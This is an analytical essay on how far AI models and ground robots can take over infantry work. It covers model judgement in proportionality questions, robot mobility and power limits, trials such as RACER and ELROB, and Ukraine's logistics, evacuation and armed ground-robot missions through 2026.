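But the models differed from people in ways that matter for an army. Their answers varied less, they sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they tended to favour governments and companies. Lawyers often judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have done, and a model with a similar leaning might be too generous to the army that uses it. Uniformity is also a risk, because the same model in a thousand robots could repeat the same misjudgement a thousand times, while a sergeant with a strange idea of what is reasonable affects only one squad.

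The study doesn't prove that models would have these faults in combat, because the questions gave almost no context, the models had to answer without showing any reasoning, and nobody was in danger. However, Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States has already used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that adoption has far outpaced the ability to test the models for real-world use.

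### Has the 2018 forecast expired?

The UK Ministry of Defence expected the era of narrow AI to continue "for some time" and limited its forecast to that era. General intelligence, which the ministry defines as a machine's ability to match the human brain at everything, has not arrived. Models fall short of that standard when they respond too slowly to track a moving target, or when they are worse than young adults at judging their own reliability.

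But the forecast was meant to hold only until such a machine was close, and some of its assumptions have already failed. General-purpose models are much less likely to break down on unfamiliar problems in the way the ministry described. The ministry also expected people to stay better than machines at understanding context "for a long time", which is now doubtful for everyday situations described in words or shown in an ordinary photograph.

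Other parts of the forecast did not depend on AI being narrow. An enemy will try to deceive a general-purpose model too, and a model can't learn a local fact that nobody has recorded or mentioned. Opening doors and shifting debris also depend on a robot's hardware, which is improving separately from the models that might control it.

AI's progress in mathematics makes general intelligence look close, but military judgement may be further off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or the result of a chess game at once, but no program can reliably judge whether a platoon was right to hold its fire.

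The forecast is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that machines can recognise vehicles, since people can check the answers and developers can train on them. It is still a reasonable guess about the decision a soldier faces when judging whether a child with a gun is a threat. The main reason used to be that software was narrow. Now it is that good examples are scarce, enemies try to deceive the machine, and people can't always agree afterwards on what the soldier should have done.

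## Why is infantry work hard for machines?

Even a robot with perfect judgement would have to reach the place where that judgement was needed. To decide what to do about an armed child upstairs, for example, it might first have to cross the street, get through the front door and climb the stairs. A better AI model would help with some of this, but the robot would still need the right hardware, such as fingers, a large enough battery and a body that can get over a fence. Infantry soldiers also use the same body for very different jobs, so a machine that does one job well replaces only part of a soldier's work.

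| Task | What it takes | Machines by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving over any ground | Legs that cope with mud, fences, stairs and ladders; noticing ditches and soft ground | Some vehicles drive themselves for miles across country; woods and narrow gaps still stop many |
| Carrying | Strength and balance under a heavy load, for days | Good wherever a vehicle can go |
| Digging | Hours of labour; choosing a spot with cover and a view | Excavators dig fast where they can reach |
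| Watching | Staying alert and quiet in the dark; noticing what is out of place | Cameras outlast people, but unusual behaviour can fool the software |
| Shooting | Steady aim; knowing when to start, shift and stop | Robotic guns aim very well but judge the situation badly |
| Clearing rooms and trenches | Doors, corners and close fighting; telling fighters from families | Robots scout ahead and people go in |
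| Searching | Fingers that can feel a wire or a hidden pocket; knowing what looks odd | Robot arms can handle some objects, usually under remote control |
| Handling prisoners and civilians | Restraining people without injuring them; talking and calming | Software can translate, but people do the rest |
| Evacuating wounded | Lifting gently, stopping bleeding, deciding who goes first | Vehicles can carry casualties, but someone usually has to load them |
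| Holding a place for weeks | Living on site, repairing equipment, repelling attacks | Machines need people to recharge, repair and resupply them |

Unlike people, machines don't get bored or tired when keeping watch. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2018 that people pay poor attention when they only have to monitor something. It quoted an American general, Michael Vane, on the difficulty of staying vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A camera can keep watching for as long as it has power, but someone still has to work out what an alarm means.

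Digging is less promising. An excavator moves earth much faster than a soldier with a spade, but it needs a route to the position, and enemy drones can easily spot it. Ares & Athena, a magazine from a British Army research centre, predicted in 2024 that infantry somewhere would still be digging trenches "long into the 21st century".

### One assault on a building

Suppose a platoon is making the kind of assault the UK Ministry of Defence described in 2018. It has to take a two-storey house on the far side of a square, with fighters and perhaps a family inside.

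Robots can do much of the work outside a building. C4ISRNET's *Robots in the ranks* describes a trial at Fort Moore, Georgia, in which 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles attacked a building. Robots with smoke generators went first and laid a screen. Others, with tethered drones, jammed enemy signals and extended the soldiers' radio network. The soldiers then crossed the open ground to the building.

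An assault on a building also needs covering fire to keep the defenders away from the windows. Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, has watched many trials of armed ground robots. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024), he writes that these machines have delivered far more accurate and responsive covering fire than a human machine-gunner. But he has also seen them keep shooting at targets they had already killed. When the assault team reaches the wall, the gun has to stop firing or aim at another window, and a mistake could kill the team.

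The next obstacle is the door. A robot with an arm can turn a handle, or a robot can carry an explosive charge to a locked door, but nobody knows beforehand which method will work. A soldier tries the handle, kicks the door, notices that a wardrobe is blocking it and goes round to the back with a sledgehammer.

If the defenders have blocked the ground floor, the platoon may put a ladder up to a window. A tracked robot can't climb it because it has nothing to grip the rungs with. Researchers at ETH Zurich got a four-legged robot up ladders in 2024 by fitting it with hooked feet, so the ministry's description, "exceptionally difficult or impossible", is now too strong for climbing the ladder alone. That robot would still have to get through the window and work inside on its hooked feet. A small drone can fly in through a broken window, but a closed bedroom door will stop it.

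Tracked and four-legged robots can climb clear stairs, but after a fight the stairs may be covered in bricks, bedding and part of the ceiling. Soldiers pull the pile apart, feeling which pieces are loose and which are holding something up. The ministry listed touch, pressure and objects that change shape among the things machines handled badly, and moving a wet mattress off a staircase involves all three. Walls also weaken radio signals, so an operator outside may lose contact with the robot just when it gets stuck.

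Inside each room, the soldiers have to decide who is a threat, and no rule fully settles that. According to Small Wars Journal, the team then disarms any fighters, moves the wounded aside for treatment, searches for hidden weapons and intelligence, marks the room as clear and goes on to the next. Nearly all of this is manual work, done close to people who may be frightened, injured or still dangerous.

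The journal predicts that robots will take over in stages. They would start by locating people in the rooms, and later versions would breach doors and guard the assault team's rear. Armies already have small robots that soldiers can throw into a room to scout it. Scouting is a sensible place to start because the first person through a door is in great danger, and even a robot that only draws fire may save a life.

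### Power, weight and noise

A soldier can hold a trench for two weeks on food, water and a little sleep. If a robot in the same trench needed 200 watts for its cameras, computer and radio, it would use about 67 kilowatt-hours in that time. Storing that much energy would take more than 300 kilograms of good lithium batteries. A generator and its fuel would weigh much less, but an enemy could hear the engine and detect its heat. The robot could switch off most of its equipment until a simple sensor detected movement, but it would then fail to respond to anything the sensor missed.

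Driving at speed takes far more power. DARPA gave the test vehicles in RACER, its off-road driving programme, an extra 7 kilowatts of electrical power, and their sensors and computers collected four terabytes of data an hour. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The comparison is rough, because 7 kilowatts is the power available rather than the power used, and it also has to run sensors such as laser scanners. But it helps explain why self-driving vehicles aren't small.

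A larger robot can also carry more. According to *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a Harvard report by two military reservists, the US Army wanted a robotic "mule" that could carry 1,000 pounds for a nine-soldier squad over 60 miles in under 72 hours. That would take about 110 pounds off each soldier. But the squad can't lift such a vehicle over a wall, and has to leave it behind where the path gets too narrow.

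A machine can be too noisy for infantry to use. In 2015 the US Marine Corps shelved a four-legged robot mule called LS3, partly because its petrol engine was loud enough to give away a patrol. Electric motors are quieter, but their batteries are a problem too.

A robot's sensors can also reveal its position. Many self-driving vehicles measure distances with radar or with *lidar*, which uses laser pulses, and an enemy can detect both. If these are switched off, the robot has to rely on cameras, and Luber and Navas warn that dust, smoke, rain and mud degrade those. They add that an unusually shaped vehicle tends to attract fire.

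### Why driving is harder than flying

A drone flying at fifty metres has few obstacles to avoid and doesn't need firm ground. A ground vehicle has to find out whether a field is firm before driving onto it. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the vehicle uses its sensors to map its surroundings, estimates which parts it can cross and plans a path through them. A program that judges only by shape may treat tall grass as a solid obstacle, and a bush can hide the ground behind it.

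Ditches are especially hard to detect because nothing sticks up above the ground. From a distance, a camera sees only the top of the ditch's far wall. On level ground, the height of this visible strip is about *h* × *w* / *d*, where *h* is the camera's height, *w* the width of the ditch and *d* the distance to it. For a camera 1.5 metres up and a ditch one metre wide and 20 metres away, the strip is 7.5 centimetres high, and grass may cover it. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second would reach the ditch in two seconds.

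Terrain also interferes with remote control. In May 2026, NATO tested ground robots in Latvia during an exercise called Crystal Arrow. Defense News (2026) reports that dense, boggy woodland disrupted the robots' satellite link, so the commander had to plan the advance around the trees. However, on one day of the exercise it was too windy for drones, and a small wheeled robot scouted up to 15 kilometres away instead. A ground robot can also stop and wait without using energy to stay in the air.

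### How well robots drove in recent trials

According to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (RACER), off-road autonomy lagged behind self-driving on roads because the terrain is complex and military vehicles have to cross it quickly. It has since improved much. DARPA reported at the time that RACER teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles in early 2022 and reached just under 20 miles an hour. By 2024 the vehicles had nobody aboard, and in Texas they completed over 30 runs of three to ten miles, more than 150 miles in total, on ground new to both teams' software. DARPA (2024) found that they performed equally well at night.

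DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), published near the end of the programme, announced that the software could drive suitable vehicles without satellite positioning or a mapped route. In October 2025, army engineers used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. The next month, soldiers used smaller RACER vehicles as long-range scouts in a live exercise against other troops. Retraining the software for new terrain took a day instead of weeks.

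These results show that machines can drive across rough country. They are weaker evidence that machines can do so in combat, where mud may cover the sensors and the enemy is shooting at the vehicle. DARPA's announcement also gives no failure rate, and it encourages private investment in the technology.

Triest and colleagues do report failures. They sent a full-sized all-terrain vehicle round a snowy 1.4-kilometre course with four versions of their driving software. The best version averaged about 4.5 metres a second, hit nothing and needed a person to step in once. The others needed between one and four interventions, and each had at least one collision. Traffic cones were a particular problem because the training data had none. At one intervention every 1.4 kilometres, the supply robot's eight-kilometre journey would need five or six interventions. They designed the course to be difficult,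 though, so an ordinary route might need fewer.

The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) tests a wider range of machines. The June 2026 trial, held on a Swiss army training area at Thun, had 21 teams and five kinds of task, of which "Mule" was the most popular. ELROB's *Transport* (2025) requires a robot that can carry at least 150 kilograms to follow a person along a route of about 300 metres, then shuttle back and forth by itself as often as it can in roughly half an hour. The organisers may put fences, trenches and dead ends in its way, or change the route.

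The Ziesel, a vehicle from the German firm Diehl Defence, won. But *ELROB 2026* (2026), an account by the organising institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, concluded that no system fully met all the requirements. The vehicles were mature, but their automated driving had trouble in woods, in narrow passages and around moving obstacles, and the institute judged their AI not ready for the front line.

Machines also broke down. *ELROB 2026* (Community Practitioner, 2026) reports that one team's motor controller failed before its run. Half the team drove to Stuttgart overnight for a replacement, and the robot then completed most of its mission. An infantry company holding a wood can't count on getting a part that way. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale off-road vehicle that drives itself at 6 to 10 metres a second, and reports that reliability depended on cooling, safety hardware and ease of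 repair as well as algorithms.

RACER vehicles could drive for miles, while many ELROB robots struggled over 300 metres. Part of the reason is probably money, since some ELROB teams were students and DARPA funded its teams for years. The tasks also differed. A vehicle crossing open country can go round most obstacles, but a robot on a footpath between trees often has to go through the gap or turn back. Infantry spend much of their time in confined places like the footpath.

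The German Army's trial at Bergen in autumn 2026 had similarly mixed results. In *Experimental series 'Land'*, Cazalet (2026) describes a drone dropping a box precisely onto a ground robot, which immediately drove away with it. A larger transport drone took off noisily but landed again a few seconds later. Rheinmetall's six-wheeled Ermine moved into position under remote control.

### Humanoid robots and hands

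A robot with arms and legs might eventually use the doors, ladders and tools that people use. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest AI model for controlling robots, which achieved 96 per cent success with a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked.

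Its scores on other manual tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent for moving a cup from a hook to a table, and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent on these tasks, so progress is very fast.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If searching a house took ten steps and a robot succeeded at each 96 per cent of the time, it would complete all ten about two times in three. At 75 per cent a step, it would do so about once in eighteen attempts. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the robot gets one try at each step. A factory robot that drops a bracket can usually pick it up and try again, but a robot that pulls a tripwire can't undo the mistake with a second try.

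Google's scores are better evidence that robots will soon be useful in depots and workshops, where an army can keep the floor clear and the batteries charged, than in infantry work. The scores don't measure strength, endurance or the ability to work near an enemy.

### How many soldiers does a robot replace?

Watling considers a 12-soldier squad of three fire teams that is given a surveillance drone and a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun and sensors. The vehicle can't attack a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners, so the squad still needs the two teams that make the assault. Any reduction in soldiers must come from the third team, which provides covering fire.

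The gun vehicle needs a soldier to oversee it, since Watling has seen such machines get stuck at obstacles as simple as a farm gate. That soldier needs a companion, who can help if the soldier is wounded and make it easier to stay calm. The drone operator can't see much beyond a screen or goggles, so shouldn't join the assault or sit alone near the enemy. If each fire team has four soldiers, the new squad has eleven: eight in the assault, two with the vehicle and one flying the drone. It could manage with ten if the drone operator doubled as the companion, but a companion wearing goggles could hardly keep watch. Watling concludes that the squad may become much more lethal without necessarily getting smaller.

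Keeping the vehicle running takes more people. Someone charges or refuels it, a mechanic looks after the tracks and motor, and a software specialist updates and debugs its programs. In trials in Britain and the United States, Watling saw autonomous vehicles drive into ground too soft to hold them. They are too heavy to lift, so the battalion needs a towing vehicle, which needs its own maintenance and perhaps two crew. That makes five jobs, although the same five people could serve several squads.

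Armies can somewhat reduce the number of soldiers they need by grouping robots together. Watling thinks that two soldiers could oversee the missile robots of an entire anti-tank platoon. But continuous cover in eight-hour shifts would take six, plus others to guard them. New machines can also create work that nobody did before. Reaper drones, flown by two-person crews on the ground, replaced crewed aircraft, but by the 2010s up to 150 people might be involved in keeping one on station, many of them analysing what it recorded.

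Luber and Navas recognise the same difficulty, which they call the "one robot, two soldiers" problem. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Seventeen international teams deliver impressive performance in the European Land Robot Trial* describes three people operating one robot at ELROB in 2024. One man steered it through a tunnel to rescue two dummies while two colleagues watched monitors. Luber and Navas nevertheless want the Pentagon to field hundreds of autonomous vehicles by 2028 and stop buying ground vehicles that can't take autonomy software. Their best example is a convoy in which several driverless trucks follow one with a driver.

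Better software will probably reduce the supervision that uncrewed vehicles need. A vehicle that can deal with a farm gate doesn't need a soldier beside it for that, and at Bergen a single soldier controlled seven attack drones at once. But software can't tow a vehicle out of a bog or replace a broken track.

An army might reasonably want a robot even if it doesn't reduce the number of soldiers needed, because a mechanic several kilometres back is usually in less danger than a machine-gunner facing the enemy.

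### Redesigning the fight

Machines often succeed by doing a job differently from people, as a washing machine cleans clothes without scrubbing them on a board. An army could avoid the ladder by sending an explosive drone through the window, or by surrounding the house and waiting. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Army wants robots to help a squad keep contact with the enemy at greater depth and for longer, so that the squad leader can use every available weapon.

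Crystal Arrow gave some support to this approach. The attacking side pushed back the defenders' flanks with ground robots and drones, without direct contact between soldiers. One robot, about the size of a toy car, could carry a 15-kilogram anti-tank mine into a position at over 40 kilometres an hour. But the defenders had never faced ground robots, and the attacking commander called the robots a surprise for both sides. An enemy who expected them would dig ditches, string wire and jam their links.

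Redesign works best when the aim is to drive the defenders out or kill them. If there are hostages or a family in the house, the army can't blow up the house and may not be able to wait. An explosion could also bury documents the army wants to read. In those cases somebody has to go in, and the doors, stairs and debris are as much of a problem as before.

The army may need to stay afterwards, and the UK Ministry of Defence doubted that allies, enemies or the public would regard machines as the same commitment as "boots on the ground". It gave the example of an American underwater drone that the Chinese navy pulled out of the sea and kept for five days. The navy probably would not have done this to a crewed warship. Similarly, an enemy might carry off a robot guarding a crossroads if seizing a soldier would be too risky.

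## What have ground robots done in Ukraine?

Ukraine has used ground robots in war on a larger scale than any other country. Most are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that a person steers using a camera feed. The army needs them mainly because of attack drones. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes a battlefield where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line, a strip known as the *kill zone*.

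Ground robots now cover much of the last stretch of the supply route to soldiers' positions, which soldiers would otherwise walk. Large trucks can bring supplies only to distribution points in the rear. From there, soldiers move them by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally on foot. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, points out that each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

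### Missions in 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots. LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026) lists the figures for January to July, and Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the October figure. The figures for August and November, and the January to November total of 203,019, come from *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* by UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet. Subtracting the other months from that total leaves about 28,450 missions for September.

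| Month (2026) | Missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,969 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | about 28,450 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

In November the robots completed a mission every 82 seconds on average. The monthly total had risen about elevenfold in a year, from just over 2,900 according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026). Growth slowed sharply in the autumn, but the daily rate still rose by nearly 5 per cent from October to November.

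Up to May, the growth came from more units using robots, not from each unit using them more. Bidochko reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit work out at 64 in January and 61 in May.

The ministry collects these figures from Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, where units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment in an online market. Units therefore have a reason to record missions that they might once have left out, and perhaps to split one load between two trips. Specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster, check the entries, which makes it harder to invent missions. But the count leaves out failures, so it can't show how often robots fail to arrive.

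At least one news report, Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*, seems to have misread the count. It describes more than 9,000 missions in one month by robots equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons, which could lead readers to think that armed robots were attacking Russian positions 300 times a day. The 9,000 figure matches the ministry's total for March, which LB.ua lists as logistics and evacuation.

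### Supplies and casualties

The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion of ground robots, but only about 2 per cent of the robots' tasks are combat. Roughly 19 in 20 are logistics or evacuation, according to Bidochko. The Khartiia Brigade of the National Guard, another early user, reports the same pattern.

The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares an earlier monthly figure of 200 tonnes to 10,000 soldiers each carrying 20 kilograms. "10,000 trips" would be more accurate, since one soldier could make several in a month, but each trip would have taken someone through the kill zone on foot.

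Ground robots share this work with drones. Large aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. Drones have an advantage where the ground is impassable, but a wounded soldier usually has to leave by land.

In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. They sent a Bizon ground robot to fetch a casualty, a trip of about 12 kilometres each way that took 12 hours. An attack drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operator, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case, a soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre journey.

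Bidochko argues that losing seven robots to rescue one man was justified because the alternative was to send human rescue teams repeatedly across the same ground. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

### Armed robots, from Khartiia to Lyman

Few ground robot missions involve combat, but those that do get most of the publicity. In December 2024, Khartiia announced an assault by machines without infantry near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), a US Army analysis, reports that more than 50 machines took part and that planning began in July. Large drones watched the area, laid mines and relayed radio signals. Ground robots carried machine guns or explosives, and small attack drones supported them. Two machines got stuck in mud, but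 Russian fire destroyed none. The Russians left their positions, and Ukrainian soldiers then had to go in to secure and hold them.

The public evidence for this assault comes almost entirely from the brigade. Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reported that the brigade's spokesman described the attack on national television. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) noted that he did not specify the date or the positions destroyed. Boyer took the loss figures from a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, so the American analysis doesn't independently confirm them.

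In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced another first, that machines had captured a Russian position and its defenders the previous July. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) traces the announcement to a post by the 3rd Assault Brigade, whose aerial drones and explosive-laden ground robots had wrecked a dugout. As another robot approached, two survivors threw out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. According to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*, an aerial drone led them to waiting Ukrainian infantry.

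The robots attacked the position and escorted the prisoners, while people steered the robots and took the prisoners into custody. *'Robots don't bleed'* quotes the mission's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as saying that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired". The unit may not have fired any guns, but the defenders surrendered after explosions destroyed their shelter.

Zinkevych is also the source for the best-known case of a robot in defence. In late 2025, a remotely controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) quotes Zinkevych saying that no soldier was at the position. But somebody operated the gun, and somebody reloaded and maintained the robot every 48 hours, about 22 times. How impressive this is depends on how hard the Russians tried to take the position,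 because a robot that can keep a few infiltrators away from a trench for weeks might not survive a determined attack.

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman. The Lowy Institute says this was probably the first surrender of its kind, though the 3rd Assault Brigade had reported one six months earlier. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that more than 100 Russians had surrendered that winter because of uncrewed systems, a figure that isn't limited to ground robots.

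The same month, the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines into a building where Russian soldiers were sheltering. Blowing up the building meant the brigade didn't have to clear it. *How drones and ground robots are reshaping war in Ukraine* (Zander, 2026) describes soldiers near Kupiansk in February using remotely controlled vehicles to deliver supplies and support combat. The vehicles could carry weapons and scout enemy positions.

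The 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots in an assault in May. According to *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a Russian-language news report from Ukraine's 24 Канал, one robot distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter.

In July, the 123rd Brigade sent an uncrewed boat to Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. The boat released a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, which drove ashore and fired at targets. Ukrainian commandos had raided the same place in August 2024, destroyed equipment and withdrawn. Bidochko's account of the robot landing comes from the brigade's fighters, who say it was probably the first of its kind. Using the robot spared the brigade's soldiers a landing under fire, but a raid is an easier test than an attack meant to hold ground, because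 nobody has to stay.

Ukraine then used robots in a larger offensive. During Operation Vivaldi, in September and October 2026, the Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres around Lyman, according to 24 Канал. UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon* describes a tactic called Griffin, in which heavy drones dropped ground robots up to 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. The robots could then skip the part of the journey where they are most likely to get stuck or hit a mine.

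The largest known assault by armed ground robots came shortly afterwards, also near Lyman, and seems to have failed. Russian Telegram channels reported that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 robots against Russian positions. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were built to blow themselves up. No Ukrainian infantry took part. The channels claimed that Russian forces had stopped the robots and, according to 24 Канал, credited attack drones and air-dropped bombs.

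Russian channels have an obvious interest in reporting a victory, but *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026), which appeared in a Ukrainian publication, also accepted that the Russian drones had won. It suggested that the next 28 robots might get through. 24 Канал took comfort in calling the assault the first in history by robots alone, although Khartiia had carried one out almost two years earlier. It argued more convincingly that a failed attack of this size would normally have killed and wounded many soldiers, whereas Ukraine lost only machines.

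### Who drives the robots?

People still drive the vehicles that carry supplies to the front in Ukraine, so these missions don't prove that the job was easier to automate than the scheme of data and judgement suggested. RAND describes the vehicles as mostly remotely operated, with autonomy limited to particular jobs such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. Bidochko finds that most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and that operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 per cent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous.

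Ground robots are behind aerial drones in autonomous navigation. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told reporters in February 2026 that Ukraine had experimented with autonomous navigation on the ground but hadn't made it reliable. A ground robot needs constant attention, while an aerial drone can fly itself to a series of points, circle, and reconnect after a short break in the signal.

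The RACER vehicles can drive themselves across rough country, but a Ukrainian supply robot has to be cheap enough to lose. RAND notes that putting the computer needed for self-driving on board makes each robot more expensive and complex, while keeping the computer in the rear makes the robot depend on its radio link again.

Some of the restraint is deliberate. Small Wars Journal quotes a Ukrainian official who opposes letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in areas where the army is fighting. Better navigation would let operators concentrate on the decision to shoot, but it wouldn't remove the official's objection.

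Each additional robot generally needs another operator, according to Bidochko. That operator also has to stay in touch with the pilots of the drones overhead, who can see the route. One soldier said a Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or nearly five hours a trip. If every mission in November took that long, operators spent about 156,000 hours steering, the equivalent of roughly 650 people working eight hours a day without a day off.

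This is a small number of drivers for an army of Ukraine's size, but it excludes mechanics and other support staff. An expert interviewed in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* described training as a strategic need, because more robots require more operators, technicians and planners. The Ukrainian government opened the first school for ground-robot operators in November 2024, and seven private schools had ministry certification by mid-2026. RAND concludes that remote operation doesn't greatly reduce the total number of people required. Its main benefit is that operators survive when their robots are destroyed.

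### How robots get lost

Mines, attack drones, small-arms fire and mud stop ground robots. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The chief executive of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. At that rate, the brigade would lose 730 to 1,825 a year.

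Robots are slow, with typical speeds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, and their heat makes them visible to drones at night. More armour would protect them better but make them heavier, hotter and more expensive. Ukraine has mostly chosen to accept the losses and replace the machines quickly. By August 2026 the ministry had contracts for more than 22,000 robots for the year, almost twice the number for all of 2025.

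The control link is another weak point. Designers built many of the early robots for a range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres. Crews switch between ordinary radio, Starlink satellite terminals, relay drones and fibre-optic cable, each of which can fail:

- Enemy jamming, hills or bad weather can cut off a radio signal.
- Starlink often can't send enough data for continuous video from an armed robot, and since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers against the frequencies it uses.
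- Nobody can jam a cable, but it limits how far the robot can go, and shrapnel or rough ground may cut it.

If the operator loses the video feed, the robot may stop in a crater or on an open road, where a drone can destroy it. The Atlantic Council describes ground robots as harder to jam than aerial drones, while 24 Канал says terrain and vegetation make radio conditions much more difficult for them. Both could be right, since a hill that shields the robot from a jammer may also block its operator's signal.

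Russia also has ground robots, and Ukraine's figures for destroying them don't agree. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. Some of the gap may come from counting robots that were hit but not destroyed, or counting a robot twice because drones hit it twice. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to treat exact loss figures from either side with caution.

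### Replacing infantry or supplying them?

Some Ukrainian officers want robots to replace infantry. Andriy Biletskyi, the commander of the Third Army Corps, has argued that units which actively use ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles* quotes an officer responsible for developing the machines, who spoke of giving the army robots "that can replace the infantry".

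Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, concludes that machines are already replacing infantry in many cases. Front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres. But in this account, aerial drones, sensors, minefields and artillery fill the gaps as well as ground robots. The units are short of soldiers because Ukraine can't recruit and keep enough of them, not because commanders found that they could spare them.

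Other observers think robots mainly support infantry. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that they already reduce casualties but current technology can't replace people at scale. For example, the Atlantic Council says soldiers still have to clear and hold buildings when small groups of Russians slip into a town. RAND expects robots to have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

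The combat record fits this second view better, because soldiers had to secure the ground near Lyptsi and take charge of the prisoners from the dugout. The robot that held a position for 45 days comes closest to replacing an infantry soldier, but it did only one part of the job.

Supply is also infantry work. A platoon that no longer sends soldiers back for water and ammunition can hold its trench with fewer people, or hold it better with the same number. 24 Канал writes that machines in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry soldiers during Operation Vivaldi, a figure it derives from Zinkevych's estimate that robots did up to 80 per cent of the logistics and 90 per cent of the casualty evacuation. If the figure is sound, those soldiers would probably have carried loads and stretchers rather than stormed trenches.

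That makes Biletskyi's 30 per cent plausible as a cut in the number of people exposed at the front, but nobody has shown that it has happened. A proper test would compare how many infantry similar units need to hold similar ground with and without robots, and mission totals and tonnages don't provide that comparison. A brigade missing half its soldiers would also seem to have replaced them with robots, even if it was only running a greater risk of losing its positions. In 2024 the General Staff used a model to forecast that systematic use of robots could cut personnel losses by up to 30 per cent in the units they support, but that forecast doesn't measure how many soldiers robots have replaced.

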